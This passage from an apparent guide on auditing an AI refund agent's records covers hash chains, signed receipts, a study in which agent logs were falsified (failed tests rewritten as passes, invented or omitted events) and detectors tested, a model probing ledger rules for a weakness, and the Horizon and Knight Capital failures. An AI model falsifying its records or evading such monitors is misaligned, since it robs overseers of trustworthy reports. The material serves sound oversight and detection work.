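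Numbering covers only the routes that have a recorder, so a payment the agent made through a web browser might never receive a number. Sardianos and colleagues therefore want the operator to publish, before the system starts, a signed list of the routes it records and the routes it knows it doesn't record. An investigator could later use the list to tell whether missing evidence has disappeared or nobody planned to collect it. HANSARD is a proposed design, so its value in practice is unknown.

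### Receipts signed by the receiving service

The payment processor could also give the retailer a digitally signed receipt for each refund. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but anyone can check it with the matching public key, so the harness could hide a receipt but not forge one.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, turns this idea into a protocol called Sello. Applied to a refund, it would work as follows:

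1. The agent presents an authorization token to the processor. The token contains a public encryption key belonging to the retailer.
2. The processor carries out or refuses the request. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
3. The processor encrypts the receipt so that only the retailer can read it, signs it, and publishes it in a transparency log.
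4. The retailer later collects the receipts for that token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.3, not counting network time. The retailer could check 40,000 receipts in about 13 seconds. But the processor has to agree to issue them, and Figuera says no service issues them yet or has a reason to. Legal requirements could change that, and so could payment systems that require a receipt before settling.

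Receipts do not guarantee completeness either. An agent leaves no receipt when it acts through a service that doesn't issue them. A transparency log could return only ten of an agent's twenty receipts, and each of the ten would pass every cryptographic test. Figuera suggests publishing receipts in several logs or downloading a whole log and searching it locally. A service could also sign a false receipt, and even an accurate one may show only that the payment processor accepted the instruction, not that the money arrived.

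The retailer can choose among these measures according to the problem it wants to expose.

| Problem | What can expose it | Whose cooperation the retailer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with limited access edits an old entry | Hash chain | Nobody else's |
| An administrator rewrites the log or removes its end | Outside checkpoint with the latest hash and the number of entries | Anyone reliable outside the company |
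| The harness omits a call that passed through the gateway | Gateway's numbered log | Possibly the vendor's, to route calls through the gateway |
| The harness records a payment that never happened | Settlement file or signed receipt | The processor's |
| The agent pays through an unrecorded route | Bank statement | The bank's |

### Whether a careful reader can spot a false record

Dai and colleagues tested whether an expert or a language model would notice something wrong in a log when the operator has no second record. They used records from five coding harnesses, which worked through fourteen programming tasks of at most seven minutes each. They recreated eight of the tasks from failures in real software and took the other six from an established benchmark.

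They took 115 records of runs driven by Claude Sonnet 5 and made one change to a copy of each. Each change removed something, rewrote something (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one), or added an event that had not happened. They refined the changes until a strong model that saw both versions side by side picked out the altered one no more often than chance. Three models and a panel of twenty people then judged the records one at a time.

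| Reader | Altered records identified | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Even with the 5 percent false alarm rate, most warnings would be wrong when few records are false. If 400 of the retailer's 40,000 records were altered, a reader as good as Claude would flag 196 of them along with 1,980 accurate ones, so only about 9 percent of its warnings would be correct.

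When the models had the records, they were able in 74 to 91 percent of runs to name the software fault that the agent had worked on, compared with 17 percent or less when they had only the finished code. But when Dai and colleagues asked them to quote the passages behind their answers and mark which rested on more than the agent's own words, Claude overstated the share that did by 18 percentage points, DeepSeek by 46 and Gemini by 55.

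Readers had particular trouble detecting missing material. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude recognised all 14 records that contained an invented sentence, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time. A reviewer deciding a refund case is in much the same position, because they read the log to understand the case rather than to check whether the log is accurate.

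### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues got much better results by comparing each record with a ledger that the harness could not write to. One program logged every message between the harness and the model, and another logged every process that started and file that changed. A third program checked the ledger and the harness's record against each other. Material found only in the ledger pointed to an omission from the harness's record, and material found only in the harness's record pointed to an invention or a rewrite.

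This comparison exposed all 28 false aider records that had passed the hash chain's test. The 64 detections out of 66 mentioned earlier came from the most realistic trial, which used 84 runs driven by GPT-5.5. The comparison rules for that trial were fixed before any of the records existed. The reverse check, which looks for inventions and rewrites, flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The check for omissions flagged 15, all because the SWE-agent harness had actually dropped tool calls.

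The reverse check raised no false alarms in 84 records, but its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5 percent. On an earlier set of runs driven by DeepSeek, the comparison with the exceptions chosen in advance found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms came from a run's last tool result, which the harness records but never sends back to the model. Further exceptions cut the false alarms to one, but the researchers wrote some of those exceptions after seeing the records. An operator that sets up such a ledger should therefore expect to adjust its rules on one batch of records and measure the false alarm rate on another.

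A log of messages is not enough if the harness also gives the model false information. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues used a program to change failed test results into passes before they reached the model or the message log. The process log still held the exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, and it revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failed test to hide. It raised no false alarms in 14 comparison runs. Similarly, if the harness altered the processor's replies, the message log would contain the altered replies, and the retailer would need the settlement file to detect the change.

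The operator could rewrite the ledger too. To check for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. This check works only if the provider keeps and releases these copies. If an operator runs a model on its own computers, there is no outside copy to compare with the ledger.

The ledger also had to be impossible to bypass. In the GPT-5.5 runs, each harness could reach the outside world only through the logging program, and no other connection succeeded. The ledger needed slightly more storage than the records it checked, but the researchers' version used 2.78 times as much because it kept every intermediate copy of some files.

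The ledger does not catch everything. The process log stores exit codes but not what a program printed, so an altered final tool result can go undetected in both logs. A model that knew the rules and tried to evade them found one weakness, which a revised rule closed. The study covers only short programming tasks run by one research team, so an operator would need new rules and a new test for payments or emails.

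### Logging and retention under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help to identify risks and major changes to the system, and must support monitoring by both the provider (roughly, the vendor) and the deployer (roughly, the operator). Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

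Under the 2026 amendment, Articles 19 and 26(6), like Article 12, apply from December 2027 for Annex III uses and from August 2028 for Annex I products. Annex III includes systems that assess people's eligibility for public benefits or their creditworthiness. An agent that handles refunds for a shop would probably not count as high-risk, but its operator could still use the rules as a minimum.

Keeping records for six months may not be long enough. Michigan's unemployment agency finished reviewing its fraud findings in 2017, and some of them dated from 2013. If it had deleted its records after six months, most of the evidence would have been gone before the review. An operator should keep the records of a decision for at least as long as customers can appeal it and its own checks can cover it.

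Article 12 also does not require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note. More detailed guidance will come from two standards. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 sets out capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The European draft prEN 18229-1 refers to that standard and is meant to support compliance with the Act. The draft's topics include choosing the events to log, monitoring by deployers, and what the instructions for use must contain, according to the German engineering association VDE.

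*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that by June 2026 ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had entered a formal round of comments. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. If the European standards bodies keep to that date, companies will have about six months before the first duties apply. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

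### Deleting personal data without losing the evidence

A thorough audit trail contains customers' messages, addresses and purchases, which the retailer may later have to delete. Deleting an entry from a hash chain would break it. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by keeping only hashes and basic details in the chain and storing the encrypted contents elsewhere. Each entry has its own key, so an auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand can receive three keys and read only those entries. To erase an entry, the operator destroys the means of decrypting it, and the chain stays valid.

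The operator has to destroy more than the entry's own key, because the system can recreate that key from the batch key. In the published design, a master secret generates the batch keys, so the operator would also have to replace that secret or protect the batch keys in another way. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this kind of erasure always satisfies EU data protection law.

Hashes can also reveal personal data. If an entry contained the hash of just a refund amount, anyone could calculate the hashes of all 100,000 amounts up to 1,000 dollars and find the one that matches. Adding a secret random value to the data before calculating the hash prevents this.

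If a system deletes its source material as soon as it has finished, nobody can check its output against the source, and encryption cannot solve that problem. Medical transcription tools record a conversation between doctor and patient and use a speech recognition model to produce a transcript or clinical note. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that one such tool, from the company Nabla, erased the original audio, which the company said was for data safety. The tool was based on Whisper, an OpenAI model that researchers had found sometimes invented sentences nobody had said. Retention terms can change, so a clinic should check its current contract and settings.

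Without the recording, a doctor can check the note only against memory. If the tool added a medicine the patient never mentioned, a hash of the note can prove that nobody has edited it since, but no record remains to show that the tool invented the medicine. A hash of the deleted recording could confirm that a surviving copy was genuine, but nobody can reconstruct the conversation from it. The same problem would arise if the retailer's agent summarised customers' phone calls and then deleted the recordings.

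A clinic can check its transcripts without keeping every recording for years, which would create a serious privacy risk. If it draws a few recordings at random each day and someone listens to them within three days, it can then delete the rest. Drawing one sample at the end of each month would require keeping every recording for at least a month. The clinic should choose the sample after the tool has written the notes, and the vendor should not know which recordings the clinic will check.

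The clinic can use daily samples to estimate how often the tool makes mistakes, but those samples won't help it settle a complaint a patient makes six months later about a recording outside the sample. The clinic could reduce this risk by letting patients read their notes while the recordings still exist and keeping any recording whose note a patient disputes.

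## When the checking data comes from the system's own vendor

The processor's settlement file is a good check on the refund agent because the agent's vendor has no part in producing it. Many operators have no such independent record. A vendor that runs the payment connection itself may give the retailer only a dashboard and a monthly payments report, so the retailer can only compare one vendor record with another. Some errors will appear in both records, and the comparison will miss them.

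If the vendor builds a payments report from the harness log, any false entry in the log also appears in the report, so comparing the two does not reveal the error. But if a program later drops a page of entries from the report, only the report is wrong, and the comparison exposes the fault.

### Degrees of dependence

The table lists possible sources of checking data for refunds, from the most dependent on the vendor to the least.

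| Checking data | Example | Errors it can expose | Errors it usually shares or misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same log, exported again | A payments report built from the harness log | Entries lost or changed during the export | Anything the harness recorded wrongly or left out |
| A separate pipeline at the same vendor | The vendor's billing count of payment calls | Faults in either pipeline after the two separate | Faults in the harness that feeds both |
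| Raw data held by the vendor | The processor's original replies, unfiltered | Mistakes in the vendor's filtering and summaries | Events the vendor never captured |
| A third party's record | The processor's settlement file | Refunds that the processor never paid or paid twice | Wrong instructions that the processor carried out correctly |
| The counterparty's own record | The customer's bank statement | Money that left the processor but never arrived | Wrong decisions about who should be paid |

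A third party's record may include details that came from the agent. The processor knows whether it paid 40 dollars, but any reason its file gives for the refund probably came from the agent's instruction. The retailer should therefore grade each field it relies on, not just the file as a whole.

Customers' own records are the most independent and the hardest to collect. For calls to the language model, the model provider also stores copies, which matched the outside ledger in the test by Dai and colleagues. These copies count as a third party's record only if the provider does not also supply the harness.

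### How much a shared source hides

Let *d* be the share of errors that a check finds when its data is clean. It is usually below 1. For example, an investigator may close a real break as a late payment. Let *c* be the shared-source fraction, the share of errors that also corrupt the checking data so that both records agree.

Out of *N* errors, *cN* leave no break, so the check finds none of them. The other (1 − *c*)*N* do leave a break, and the check finds a share *d* of these. Dividing the errors found by *N* gives

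detection rate = (1 − *c*) × *d*

The retailer's month contained 120 unpaid refunds and 60 duplicates, for a total of 180 payment errors. The table assumes that *d* is 0.95. Its third column shows the results with another check added on the same data, one that has the same detection rate but makes unrelated mistakes.

| Shared-source fraction *c* | Errors found by one check | Errors found by two checks | Most that any number of checks could find |
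|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 171 | about 180 | 180 |
| 0.1 | 154 | 162 | 162 |
| 0.5 | 86 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More checks on the same data raise the detection rate toward 1 − *c* but never above it. When half of the errors are shared, a second check finds only about 4 more errors. If the retailer instead switches to a data source that shares only a tenth of the errors, a single check finds 68 more.

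The value of *c* depends on how the vendor builds its report and on the kinds of error the agent makes. Suppose the vendor compiles the payments report from the processor's replies to the harness. Suppose also that the agent never sent 50 of the 120 unpaid refunds, and that the bank rejected the other 70 after the processor had accepted them.

Comparing the report with the agent's log exposes the 50 refunds the agent never sent, because the report has no reply for them. But the report shows an acceptance for each of the 70 rejected refunds, and it shows only one payment for each of the 60 duplicates because the reply to the first payment never reached the harness. The report and the log therefore agree on 130 of the 180 errors, so *c* is 0.72, and the check finds about 48 errors.

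The retailer can't determine *c* from a high match rate, because the two records would match perfectly whether the agent had made no errors or every error had entered both.

### Measuring the shared-source fraction

To estimate *c*, the retailer needs errors it found without the vendor's data. It can then look up each one and count how often the vendor's report contains the same mistake.

Confirmed complaints are an easy place to start. Suppose 20 customers prove with bank statements that their refunds never arrived, and the vendor's report lists all 20 as paid. The shared-source fraction for unpaid refunds is then probably above 86 percent, since a lower fraction would produce this result less than 5 percent of the time. But complaints are little help in checking duplicate payments, because few customers report them.

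A random sample avoids that bias, but errors are so rare that confirming 600 refunds with customers or their banks would turn up only three or four, too few for a useful estimate. The retailer could instead ask the processor for one week's settlement file, which may be easier to get than a permanent feed. A week contains about 7,000 refunds and 42 errors. If the vendor's report repeats 21 of the 42, *c* is about 50 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 36 to 64 percent. If it repeats none of them, *c* is probably below 7 percent.

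The retailer can also plant faults before the vendor's two records separate. Using test orders, it could have the bank reject some refunds after the processor has accepted them, or delay some of the processor's replies to cause duplicate payments. If the retailer plants 40 such faults and the vendor's report repeats 10 of them, *c* is about 25 percent, with an interval of 14 to 40 percent. The vendor should not know which orders are tests. The estimate applies to real errors only if the planted faults resemble them.

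Deleting rows from a copy of the vendor's report corrupts only one of the two records, so this test measures *d*. A matching program could find 95 percent of the deleted rows and still find none of the agent's real errors, because all of those errors are in both records.

### How Fujitsu's audit data reached the courts

The British Post Office's Horizon system shows what can happen when an organisation relies on its vendor's data to settle disputes. According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted after Horizon made it appear that money was missing from Post Office branches. Fujitsu supplied Horizon, which was conventional accounting software. It also kept the audit archive, searched it on request, and provided witness statements about the results. An operator would be in a similar position to the Post Office if its AI agent's vendor held the only logs.

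Fujitsu's contract required an audit trail of all transactions and events that nobody could alter or delete. To obtain data from it, the Post Office sent Fujitsu an Audit Record Query, or ARQ. The procedure in 2005 is set out by Patterson (2023), in *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited*, which is a Fujitsu director's evidence to the public inquiry into Horizon. A Fujitsu analyst had to:

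1. find the archived files for the branch and dates, and copy them to an audit server
2. rebuild the branch's message store, which held the records its counters had written
3. select certain fields with a query tool, such as the user, time, product, quantity and value
4. export these fields to a spreadsheet and post it to the Post Office on a CD

Fujitsu did not know how the Post Office then shared the data with the subpostmasters, who ran the branches. Lee Castleton, a former subpostmaster, received a spreadsheet of this kind when the Post Office sued him. The inquiry later asked Fujitsu for the original February 2004 records behind part of it. Fujitsu no longer had them, so nobody could compare that part with its source.

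The inquiry also asked whether ARQ data had been enough for a subpostmaster to tell whether Horizon was working correctly at their branch. Patterson answered that Fujitsu could not confirm that the data alone was enough.

### What Fujitsu's checks covered

Fujitsu checked the data it retrieved. *Horizon Data Integrity* (Jenkins, 2009), a paper by a Fujitsu engineer for the Post Office, describes three checks. A checksum stored separately from each archived file showed whether anyone had changed the file. Each transaction also had its own checksum, which showed whether the transaction had become corrupted. The counters numbered their records, and a program looked for gaps in the numbering.

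These checks can detect damage to a record after the counter has written it, but they can't show that the counter wrote the right record or that it wrote one for every transaction. Jenkins considers only equipment failures, such as a broken counter or a network fault, and not mistakes in Horizon's own programs.

Gerald Barnes, a Fujitsu software engineer, defended the archive on these grounds in an email to colleagues, *Historical Issue with Audit Data* (Barnes, 2021). He wrote that the audit software had no fault at all, and that if the accounting data was wrong, the audit system had "accurately preserved" it. This may be a fair defence of the archive, but it means comparing Horizon's accounts with the archive could not expose errors in that data. For mistakes that the counter software made before writing a record, *c* was 1, however secure the archive was.

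### Gaps and duplicates

Patterson describes several incidents that affected the archive or the data taken from it. He compiled the list from documents, without first-hand knowledge, and warns that it may be incomplete. Fujitsu had identified about 2,400 ARQ requests since November 2002 and could not investigate the data it had supplied for each one.

| What went wrong | Effect on the data | How it came to light |
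|---|---|---|
| Tapes failed at both data centres, August 2000 | Six days of records missing, later reduced to less than one | The Post Office requested data from those days in 2001 |
| An audit server ran out of space, 2003 | 11,135 entries missing from one ARQ return | Another analyst extracted the same data in 2004 |
| Two processes competed for the message store, 2007–2008 | Counters discarded some records | A branch reported an unexplained gain |
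| New retrieval software kept duplicate records, 2010 | Duplicates in about a third of returns | An analyst noticed them during a retrieval |
| Someone edited a configuration file by hand, 2015 | The archive stored some files twice | An analyst noticed duplicates in 2016 |

In each case, somebody noticed the problem while doing something else, not through a routine comparison with a record from outside Fujitsu.

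The 2007–2008 fault is the clearest example of a silent error. An end-of-day process locked the message store for 30 seconds. If a clerk was balancing the branch's accounts during that time, the counter waited 10 seconds and discarded the records it was trying to write. The clerk saw no error, and the operation appeared to succeed. The discarded records probably never received sequence numbers, in which case the check for gaps would have found nothing. Fujitsu had to look for the fault in a separate event log, which recorded the timeouts.

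Fujitsu had a possible fix in January 2008 but did not release it because the problem seemed rare. That summer, after an incident at another branch, a support specialist pointed out that Fujitsu had no way of monitoring for the fault and that subpostmasters might not report it. Fujitsu authorised a fix in September.

An internal Fujitsu document from 2008, read out at a hearing of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), acknowledged that staff had assumed the extracts were complete and that witness statements said they were. The document called it "very probable" that Horizon had similar problems elsewhere. It also warned that if Fujitsu could not identify where the data was reliable, the company would be in breach of contract and might face heavy fines.

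In January 2009, Fujitsu told the Post Office's head of information security that the fault could affect audit data. It also drafted two paragraphs about the problem for its standard witness statement. According to Patterson, a Post Office casework manager asked Fujitsu to leave them out and carry on as usual. Fujitsu then checked 195 ARQs from the period and found 27 instances of the fault. It concluded that none had affected a branch's transactions or balances. Fujitsu may be right, but it based this conclusion on its own logs.

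The duplicates in 2010 arose because the archive sometimes stored a transaction twice. Fujitsu's old retrieval software removed the extra copy, but its replacement did not. The spreadsheets also omitted the message number, which would have let a reader recognise the copies. Jenkins told colleagues that any detailed analysis of a branch's finances would give wrong results unless the analyst noticed and removed the duplicates.

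Fujitsu identified 112 affected ARQs. Some of the data had gone to the defence's expert in the prosecution of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster. A commercial director at Fujitsu wrote that he did not want to tell the Post Office it couldn't rely on branch figures. Jenkins replied that Fujitsu had to tell the Post Office as soon as possible because the data was evidence in prosecutions. Fujitsu did so on 30 June, nine days after an analyst reported the problem.

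### Two archives that became copies of each other

Until 2010, Fujitsu collected transactions with two separate programs, called harvesters, at data centres in Bootle and Wigan. If one missed some records, the other usually had them. Barnes knew of one gap in the data Fujitsu still held, and the other archive had filled it.

The new version of Horizon had only one harvester, which wrote a single file that the system then copied to the second site. The copy protected the data against a fire or a broken disk, but if the harvester missed a record, both archives would lack it. Barnes told colleagues that if they found a gap in the newer data, they would be "completely stuck". Before 2010, the archives had worked like separate pipelines at the same vendor, but after the change, comparing them was no more useful than comparing two exports of the same log.

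In December 2021, Fujitsu had to explain to the Post Office the differences between the older archives. A draft in the email chain *Historical Issue with Audit Data* (Ashford, 2021) stated that no data was missing overall. Five days later, Barnes wrote that he did not think it was feasible to prove there were no gaps, although he thought a simultaneous failure of both old harvesters was extremely unlikely.

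A complete check would have required about four million ARQs, one per branch per month. Barnes gave the price of 103 ARQs as £17,913.76, so four million would cost nearly £700 million. A colleague replied that this price would not apply to Fujitsu's own work, which would instead take staff time.

If Fujitsu had checked 2,995 randomly chosen ARQs and found no gaps, it could have concluded that gaps probably affected fewer than 0.1 percent of the branch-months. At the same price, the sample would have cost about £520,000. It would have tested whether the harvesters had collected the numbered records, but not whether the counters had recorded the right transactions.

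### An expert who relied on the vendor's account

Several hundred subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and the High Court considered whether Horizon was reliable in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019). Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), who were barristers for the subpostmasters in the case, report in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that the court found numerous problems with Horizon and ruled in the subpostmasters' favour.

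The Post Office's expert, Dr Worden, calculated that Horizon bugs were overwhelmingly unlikely to have affected any of the claimants' accounts. The judge rejected this because the calculation depended on Fujitsu having traced every incident caused by one bug, known as Dalmellington, and nobody had known about that bug for its first five years (copy of the judgment published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2026).

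Worden accepted that he had assumed Fujitsu's evidence was true. He relied mainly on a written analysis by Jenkins, who did not give evidence at the trial. Another Fujitsu witness's account under cross-examination differed markedly from his written statements, but Worden did not change his conclusions. He also continued to doubt that Fujitsu could alter a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing, even after Fujitsu employees had corrected their earlier statements and accepted that it could.

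A bug that Fujitsu had failed to find was also missing from the information Worden used, so his work was not a fully independent check, even though his method and calculations were his own. An outside expert who examines an AI agent using only the vendor's list of known faults would have the same problem, and a more sophisticated calculation would not solve it.

The judge also criticised Worden for taking no account of the subpostmasters' evidence. Subpostmasters could count the cash in their branches, which gave them a figure that Horizon had not produced. A difference between that count and Horizon's balance could have meant either that cash was missing or that Horizon was wrong.

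### What the inquiry has concluded so far

The inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports the inquiry's finding that the Post Office's leaders should have realised that Horizon had faults, yet they kept insisting that its figures could be trusted. TechMarketView (2025) quotes the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, as saying that later volumes would show "wholly unacceptable behaviour" by individuals and by the Post Office and Fujitsu as institutions.

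A year later, in July, Williams (2026) explained in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the remaining five volumes were still some months from completion, partly because people facing criticism must have a chance to respond. The inquiry has therefore not yet published its full findings on Horizon's history, and much of the detailed account of the audit data comes from Fujitsu itself.

Nigel Railton, the chair of the Post Office, apologised in response to the first volume and accepted that the organisation had not listened to postmasters. Fujitsu has conceded that ARQ data may not have been enough to judge whether Horizon was working at a branch. It told the Post Office in 2022 that it knew of no gaps in the older data when both archives were used together, and that it had found none in extracts from the newer archive.

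### What vendor data can still catch

Horizon also provides evidence for using vendor data. In 2003, a Fujitsu analyst supplied incomplete data about a branch in Forest Gate, London. A colleague extracted the branch's data again the following year, partly because the first analyst would be absent when the case came to trial. Comparing the two extracts revealed the missing entries. Both analysts worked for Fujitsu and used the same archive, but the fault had occurred during the first extraction, so it did not affect the second.

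Comparing two outputs from one vendor can reveal errors in the same way. Fujitsu's event log recorded timeouts that were absent from the message store, and the Wigan archive filled a gap in the Bootle one. The retailer could similarly compare its agent vendor's payments report with the vendor's invoice, if the vendor charges for each payment call. If the vendor reported 30,000 refunds in a month but billed for 30,060 calls, the difference would need an explanation.

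Vendor data is particularly useful for finding faults in the connection between two systems. If the retailer starts using letters in its order numbers and the vendor's import program drops every request that has one, comparing the retailer's requests with the vendor's records will reveal the problem. This comparison is easy enough to run every day. Vendor records also often contain details that nobody else has, such as the exact instructions the model received.

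A mismatch between two vendor records is stronger evidence than a match. If the records disagree, at least one is wrong or incomplete, or they cover different things, so the retailer has something specific to investigate. If they agree, the retailer has ruled out only errors that would have affected one record and not the other.

### Raw exports, audit rights and defect notices

The retailer can make the vendor's data more useful by requiring a raw export in its contract, so that it gets the original records before any program filters or summarises them. The Post Office or a defence expert could have found the 2010 duplicates if the spreadsheets had included the message numbers. Fujitsu added the numbers as a temporary measure once it knew about the problem.

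The export should run continuously and include every field and sequence number. Under Fujitsu's arrangement, the Post Office had to ask for particular branches and dates, and the contract limited the number of requests. Fujitsu also deleted archived data after 18 months, until a change agreed in 2004 extended the period to seven years. If the retailer receives the raw records every day and stores them itself, the vendor can't later lose or change the retailer's copy. But the export will still be missing any payment that the harness never recorded.

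Audit rights let the retailer inspect the vendor's systems, but they help only if the retailer can choose what to test. After the tape failures, Fujitsu staff examined the company's data centres in October 2001 while a Post Office auditor observed at two of them. The visit included tape handling, but the procedure would not have tested whether the counters recorded transactions correctly. The retailer should ask for the right to plant faults through test accounts, choose random cases, and watch the vendor retrieve the original records for those cases.

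A defect notice is the vendor's warning that its data may be wrong. In 2001 the Post Office asked for a process for alerting it to any failure in the audit trail. Fujitsu replied that it could not know whether a tape was unreadable until someone tried to read it. Fujitsu attributed its delay in reporting the lost data partly to its efforts to recover the situation "without raising undue concern". Regular test retrievals would have revealed unreadable tapes, and a fixed deadline for notices would have addressed the delay.

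A useful notice would list the dates, actions and reports the fault affects, and would reach the retailer within a few days of the fault's discovery, even if the vendor has not yet found the cause. The contract should penalise late notices more heavily than defects. Otherwise a vendor that expects a fine for admitting a defect has a reason to delay the notice.

The operator also has to act on the notice. In 2009, the Post Office received a warning and chose to leave it out of witness statements. The retailer could reduce this risk by sending every notice to someone outside the team that runs the agent, and requiring that person to reopen the affected refunds and inform the customers.

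### What assurance reports test

Vendors often offer an assurance report in place of direct access to their data. In a SOC 1 report, an independent accountant examines the vendor's controls that affect its customers' financial accounts. A SOC 2 report covers security and, if the vendor chooses, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. Processing integrity concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, so a SOC 2 report that omits it gives little evidence of whether the agent's refunds were correct.

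Both kinds of report come in two types. A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. For example, the accountant might select 25 software changes and check that a manager approved each one before release.

Such a test can expose a vendor that skips its own approval process. It might not reveal that an approved change made the harness leave out duplicate payments. The accountant usually tests samples of the vendor's controls and does not reconcile every customer's refunds with bank records, so the report provides no estimate of *c*.

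In the version of its standard witness statement read out at the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, Fujitsu described dedicated logins, password controls, a log of all extractions, and restrictions on who could make them. These measures controlled access to the data but did not check that it was right, so they could all have worked as described while a third of the spreadsheets contained duplicate transactions.

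The retailer should therefore read the scope of an assurance report before its conclusion. The report may exclude companies the vendor relies on, such as the payment processor or the model provider. Its conclusion may also depend on the customer carrying out certain checks, often including reconciliation. A retailer that skips its own reconciliation because the vendor has a clean report may be omitting a control that the conclusion depends on.

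## Turning a discrepancy into a confirmed error

When a check flags a refund, it shows only that two records or two decisions disagree. Someone still has to read the flag, or any error will stay undetected. They then have to find out whether the agent made an error and, if it did, correct it and look for others like it.

### Knight Capital's unread emails

On 1 August 2012, a fault in conventional software cost the US stockbroking firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Its own systems had started sending emails about the fault an hour and a half before the market opened. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

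Knight's order router took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had traded the right number of shares. The router ran on eight servers, but in late July a technician installed new code on only seven, and nobody checked the work. The eighth still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders with that setting activated the old function on the eighth server. Power Peg should have stopped once it had filled an order, but a change in 2005 had disabled its count of the shares traded, and Knight had not retested it.

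In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

The emails came from a different set of orders, meant for pre-market trading. Between about 8:01 and 9:30, an internal system responded to these orders by sending a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the loss.

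Knight had a second warning once trading began. Trades that its systems could not match to an unfilled customer order went into a holding account, much like the breaks in a reconciliation. Senior staff saw the account filling up when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the router, and the monitoring screen neither displayed the limit nor sent alerts. The account also held trades from several other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

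Knight had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The retailer's agent makes about 1,330 decisions a day, while Knight's router made more than a thousand trades a second. This gives the retailer more time to react, but only if each flag reaches someone who must respond to it and has the authority to stop the agent.

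### What to do with each flag

The retailer can handle every flag in the same order:

1. Assign it to a named person outside the team that runs the agent.
2. Set a deadline that reflects how quickly the harm could grow, and name the manager who takes over if the owner misses it.
3. Establish which record is wrong, using a source other than the two that disagree.
4. Stop or limit the action if the same cause could produce more errors.
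5. Identify the cause and search past actions for other errors it produced.
6. Correct the errors, then run the check on new cases to confirm that the repair worked.
7. Close the flag as an error or a false alarm and attach the evidence. If the evidence settles nothing, record the flag as unresolved.

The third step is easy to skip. If the agent's log contains a refund that is missing from the processor's file, the agent may never have paid it, the retailer may have downloaded an incomplete file, or the matching program may have misread an identifier. The processor's entry for that payment, or the customer's bank statement, would show whether the refund was paid. An employee who assumes it wasn't and sends the money again could pay the customer twice. The Post Office made a similar assumption when it blamed branch staff for the shortfalls that Horizon reported.

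Limiting an action can also cause harm, as it did when the US bank Wells Fargo responded to suspected fraud. According to *In the Matter of Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (2022), an order by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an automated system flagged accounts with suspicious deposits for employees to review. Until October 2016, the bank usually froze the customer's whole account and any others they held. Customers lost access to their money for at least two weeks on average. The bank agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings, and is paying more than $160 million to over a million customers. It later began to hold only the suspect deposit where that was enough to prevent further fraud.

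A narrower limit is often possible. In 2018, while Wells Fargo was reviewing incorrect fees on some investment accounts, it suspended the fees on some of those accounts and told the customers. If the retailer's agent was misreading one carrier's delivery dates, the retailer could send refund requests involving that carrier to employees and let the agent handle the rest. If nobody yet knows which requests are at risk, stopping all automatic refunds for a few hours is safer.

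### How many flags are real

Suppose the retailer runs a check on all 40,000 requests, of which 180 contain a payment error. The check finds 95 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 1 percent of the correct cases.

| | Errors | Correct cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 171 | 398 | 569 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 39,422 | 39,431 |
| All | 180 | 39,820 | 40,000 |

Only 30 percent of the flags are real errors. The check wrongly flags just 1 percent of correct cases, but there are 221 correct cases for every error. An employee who closed every flag as a false alarm would be right 70 percent of the time. At 15 minutes per flag, investigating them all takes about 142 hours a month, most of a full-time job.

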